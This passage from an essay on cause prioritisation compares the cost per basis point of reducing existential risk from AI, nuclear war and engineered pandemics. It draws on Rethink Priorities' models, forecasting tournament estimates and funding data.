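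The comparison depends heavily on how likely a nuclear winter would be to ruin humanity's future. Suppose $100 million of preparation removes a tenth of the existential risk from nuclear war. If that risk is 0.1%, as Ord estimates, the preparation removes one basis point at a cost of $100 million, which is more than Sempere's median for AI. If the risk is 0.55%, as the domain experts estimate, it removes 5.5 basis points at about $18 million each, which is less than that median.

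### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model is an attempt to compare these causes on a single scale. Users choose a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations. In each one, the project helps, fails or makes matters worse. The result is the average number of healthy years of life gained per $1,000, counted over the next thousand years by default.

One default project is a very large programme on AI misalignment. It has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement calculated that these settings give about a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, each basis point costs about $130 million to $330 million. People sometimes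 quote $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point for this project, which is about 80 times too low. Including the chance of harm, which the commenter left out, raises the price by about 15%.

The model's price per basis point of risk reduction is probably even higher. The software measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in risk, so the 0.6% may be a share of the existing risk. If AI carries a 10% risk, 0.6% of that is six basis points, and each costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The model's results fit this reading better. With the default settings, one run estimated that the AI programme adds 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. If 8 billion people would otherwise live through the whole thousand years, cutting the risk by one basis point saves an expected 800 million years of life and costs about $5 billion. It costs less if later catastrophes would probably have shortened that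 time.

The same run gave 132 years for a set of biosecurity projects and 21 for work at GiveWell's usual standard. The small gap between AI and biosecurity means very little. Another commenter noticed that preventing natural disasters scored about as well as work on AI, and concluded that the defaults deserved very little trust. The model's developers agreed, and said they had wanted to use the best expert opinion but couldn't get people to agree on the numbers. They added that much of the value of work on natural disasters and pandemics came from preventing disasters that kill many people without causing extinction.

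One reader objected that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success. A developer replied that the technical problems might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that somebody would solve them anyway. Even with a good solution, someone would have to persuade the companies and governments that control AI to use it. These are reasons to expect a low *s*, the share of the risk that a dollar removes, and they apply much less to stockpiling masks.

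The model's averages are also unstable when users set it to cover the far future. A few extreme cases then account for nearly all the value, so with 150,000 draws, the average effect of an AI project switches between positive and negative from one run to the next. It settles only after billions of draws.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund based on a newer model. The model compares funds for global health and animals with three specialist funds: Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks. It scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in how they treat animals, risk and the distant future. It then allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more.

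According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the split of extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes is uncertain, and small changes in it can significantly change the allocation. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, which runs two of the three funds. In its first round, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* gave out more than $700,000 following the model's allocation.

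### Would safe AI remove the other risks?

Some people give AI priority because a safe superintelligence could solve the other problems. It might design vaccines within days, or help rival governments check that they are all keeping an agreement. The argument is older than the AI-safety field, and the people who first made it used it to call for faster AI development.

In 1999 Yudkowsky told a transhumanist mailing list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) before 2015, and wanted to build a superhuman AI first. In 2000 the new Singularity Institute planned to build one, probably by 2008 or 2010. Bostrom argued the case more carefully in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He reasoned that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, so it would be better to do so early and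 use its help against the other risks.

Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20% risk, and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Hurrying superintelligence so that it comes first therefore raises the chance of survival by 16 percentage points, as long as hurrying doesn't make the AI more dangerous. If it raises the risk from AI to 36%, the gain disappears.

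No nanotechnology war happened before 2015, so a donor who had paid to speed up AI as protection against one would have paid to avert a danger that didn't arrive. Critics also mock the arithmetic behind such projects, since it could justify almost any request for money once 10⁵² future lives are at stake.

As a reason to fund AI safety today, the argument is weaker than it looks. If people avoid a pandemic in 2030, they may still go on to build safe AI and enjoy everything it brings. Let *a* be the risk from AI and *b* the risk from pandemics, and suppose humanity has to survive both:

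chance of survival = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

With Ord's figures, removing a basis point of AI risk adds 0.97 basis points to the overall chance of survival, and removing a basis point of pandemic risk adds 0.90. The difference is only 7%, but it grows with the estimate of AI risk. If AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, humanity would still face that chance after avoiding a pandemic, so removing a basis point of pandemic risk is worth about half as much as removing a basis point of AI risk.

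Timing matters more. If superintelligence arrives in ten years and either kills everyone or ends the danger from pandemics, only the pandemics of the next ten years matter. If Ord's risk of one in 30 is spread evenly over the century, those years account for 33 of its 333 basis points. A project whose benefits build up slowly over the century loses about 90% of its value, while masks that people could use next year lose almost nothing. This reasoning holds only if safe AI would end the danger, and an AI that faithfully obeys its owner won't prevent a war that the owner wants to start.

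### Catastrophes with survivors

Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave many people alive. In a recorded conversation on existential risk, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) argued about how much this matters. Karnofsky drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large area for catastrophes that people survive and a thin slice for extinction. Yudkowsky accepted both charts but argued that AI is different, because a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's future is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance.

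Karnofsky thought the distinction was too precise. Living standards have risen quickly for only a few centuries, nobody fully understands why, and a large enough shock might end that growth permanently. He still thought survivors would probably manage a second industrial revolution, and Yudkowsky doubted the common worry that a lack of easily reached oil would prevent one. If they are right, reducing the risk of a terrible pandemic by one percentage point might reduce existential risk by only about 0.01 percentage points.

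Whether some people survive a disaster matters less to a donor who counts only people now alive, because that donor also cares about everyone who dies in a disaster short of extinction. Forecasters in the tournament also answered questions about catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last column is based on the assumption that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people, so the true figures would be higher.

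| Group and risk | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 44 million |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 37 million |
| Domain experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 310 million |
| Domain experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 100 million |

By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the expected deaths from each are nearly equal. Expected deaths from nuclear war could even be higher, since a full-scale war might kill far more than 10% of humanity. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

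### Better evidence and safer bets

Donors also know more about how some of these projects would work. Clatterbuck (2024) reported in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that researchers usually expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk for $1 billion, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point. At those prices, she said, the chance of doing harm can determine whether a project is worth funding.

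Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, tentatively ranked some projects for a risk-averse donor. She put protective equipment and air filters first because their effects are fairly predictable, they help in ordinary outbreaks, and she couldn't easily see how they would make an extinction-level pandemic more likely. Faster vaccine technology ranked lower because it might also help people engineer viruses. Hunting for dangerous new viruses came last because the findings could reach someone who wants to cause a pandemic. In AI, she thought governance and testing looked fairly safe and a pause somewhat riskier, because less careful developers might use the time to get ahead.

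Karnofsky's adjustment shows how much difference better evidence could make. It shrank an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 to about 0.1. With the same prior, a biosecurity project with an estimated value of only 2 but an error of 1 is worth 1, or ten times as much. The errors may not differ this much in practice, though. Trials can show that a mask filters out particles, but they can't show how far a stockpile lowers the chance of extinction, and in every field a project's effect on that chance is a guess.

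### When AI makes the other risks worse

AI also changes the size of the other risks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. A test that spring suggested that it already could. The estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

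*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest entry that sorted AI catastrophes by takeoff speed, suggested that Open Philanthropy look into ways to prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. Whether such work is classed as "AI" or "biosecurity" doesn't change what a dollar achieves, but a donor who counts the same risk under both will overestimate the total risk.

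The overlap is also a problem in Rethink Priorities' newer model, which cuts the scores of all funds outside AI by 40% because AI might kill everyone or make their work pointless. In the comments on the announcement, Rethink Priorities said it got this figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. The cut also applies to the biosecurity and nuclear funds, even though masks could protect people from a pandemic that an AI helped to start. Rethink Priorities said future versions might treat those two funds differently. When the cut is raised to 90%, AI receives little more money, and the three catastrophic-risk funds together receive less.

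### How much money each risk receives

AI safety now receives far more from donors than nuclear risk does. Manifund's list of AI safety funders adds up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. Estimates of philanthropic funding for nuclear risk in the early 2020s ran from about $30 million to $50 million a year, after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, began to withdraw. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive the field. The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge, another member. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a single AI organisation, is about 29 times that total.

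Spending doesn't closely match the size of the risk. NASA has recently received roughly $100 million to $300 million a year for planetary defence, several times what donors give for work on nuclear war. Yet Ord estimated that nuclear war was a thousand times as likely as an asteroid to end humanity's prospects. Governments also spend billions of dollars on defence against disease, mainly to prepare for ordinary outbreaks and attacks.

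With logarithmic returns, we can work out how little a field would have to receive for its next dollar to beat a dollar for AI safety. Let *S* be a field's annual spending, *R* the size of its risk in basis points, and *q* the share of that risk which each doubling of spending removes. Then

price of the next basis point ≈ 0.69 × *S* / (*q* × *R*)

If *q* is the same in every field, the comparison depends only on each field's ratio of spending to risk. Work on another risk is cheaper than work on AI if spending on it is below AI's $1.85 billion multiplied by the ratio of that risk to AI risk.

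| Source of the probabilities | Engineered pandemics cheaper if spending is below | Nuclear war cheaper if spending is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | $620 million | $19 million |
| Domain experts | $620 million | $340 million |
| Superforecasters | $49 million | $360 million |

Spending on nuclear risk, at $30 million to $50 million, is far below the limits from both groups in the tournament. By their figures, the next dollar spent on nuclear risk removes about 7 to 12 times as much extinction risk as a dollar spent on AI, while by Ord's it removes about half as much as a dollar spent on AI. Philanthropic spending on the risk of the worst pandemics is probably between $49 million and $620 million, so the choice between AI and pandemics also depends on whose probabilities a donor accepts.

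These limits change if extra money works better in one field than in another. A handful of governments control nuclear weapons, and a charity may have little influence over them. If each doubling of spending removes only a tenth as large a share of the risk from nuclear war as it does from AI, the advantage of nuclear work on the tournament's figures roughly disappears. A donor could argue that extra money works better against pandemics, because a charity can buy equipment directly.

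Someone with $1,000 has few well-examined funds to choose from. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* let anyone support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It raised money from more than 2,000 people and granted more than $3.5 million, but Longview decided in 2026 to close it and concentrate on advising major donors. Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of work on global catastrophes in 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for review, with results due by December.
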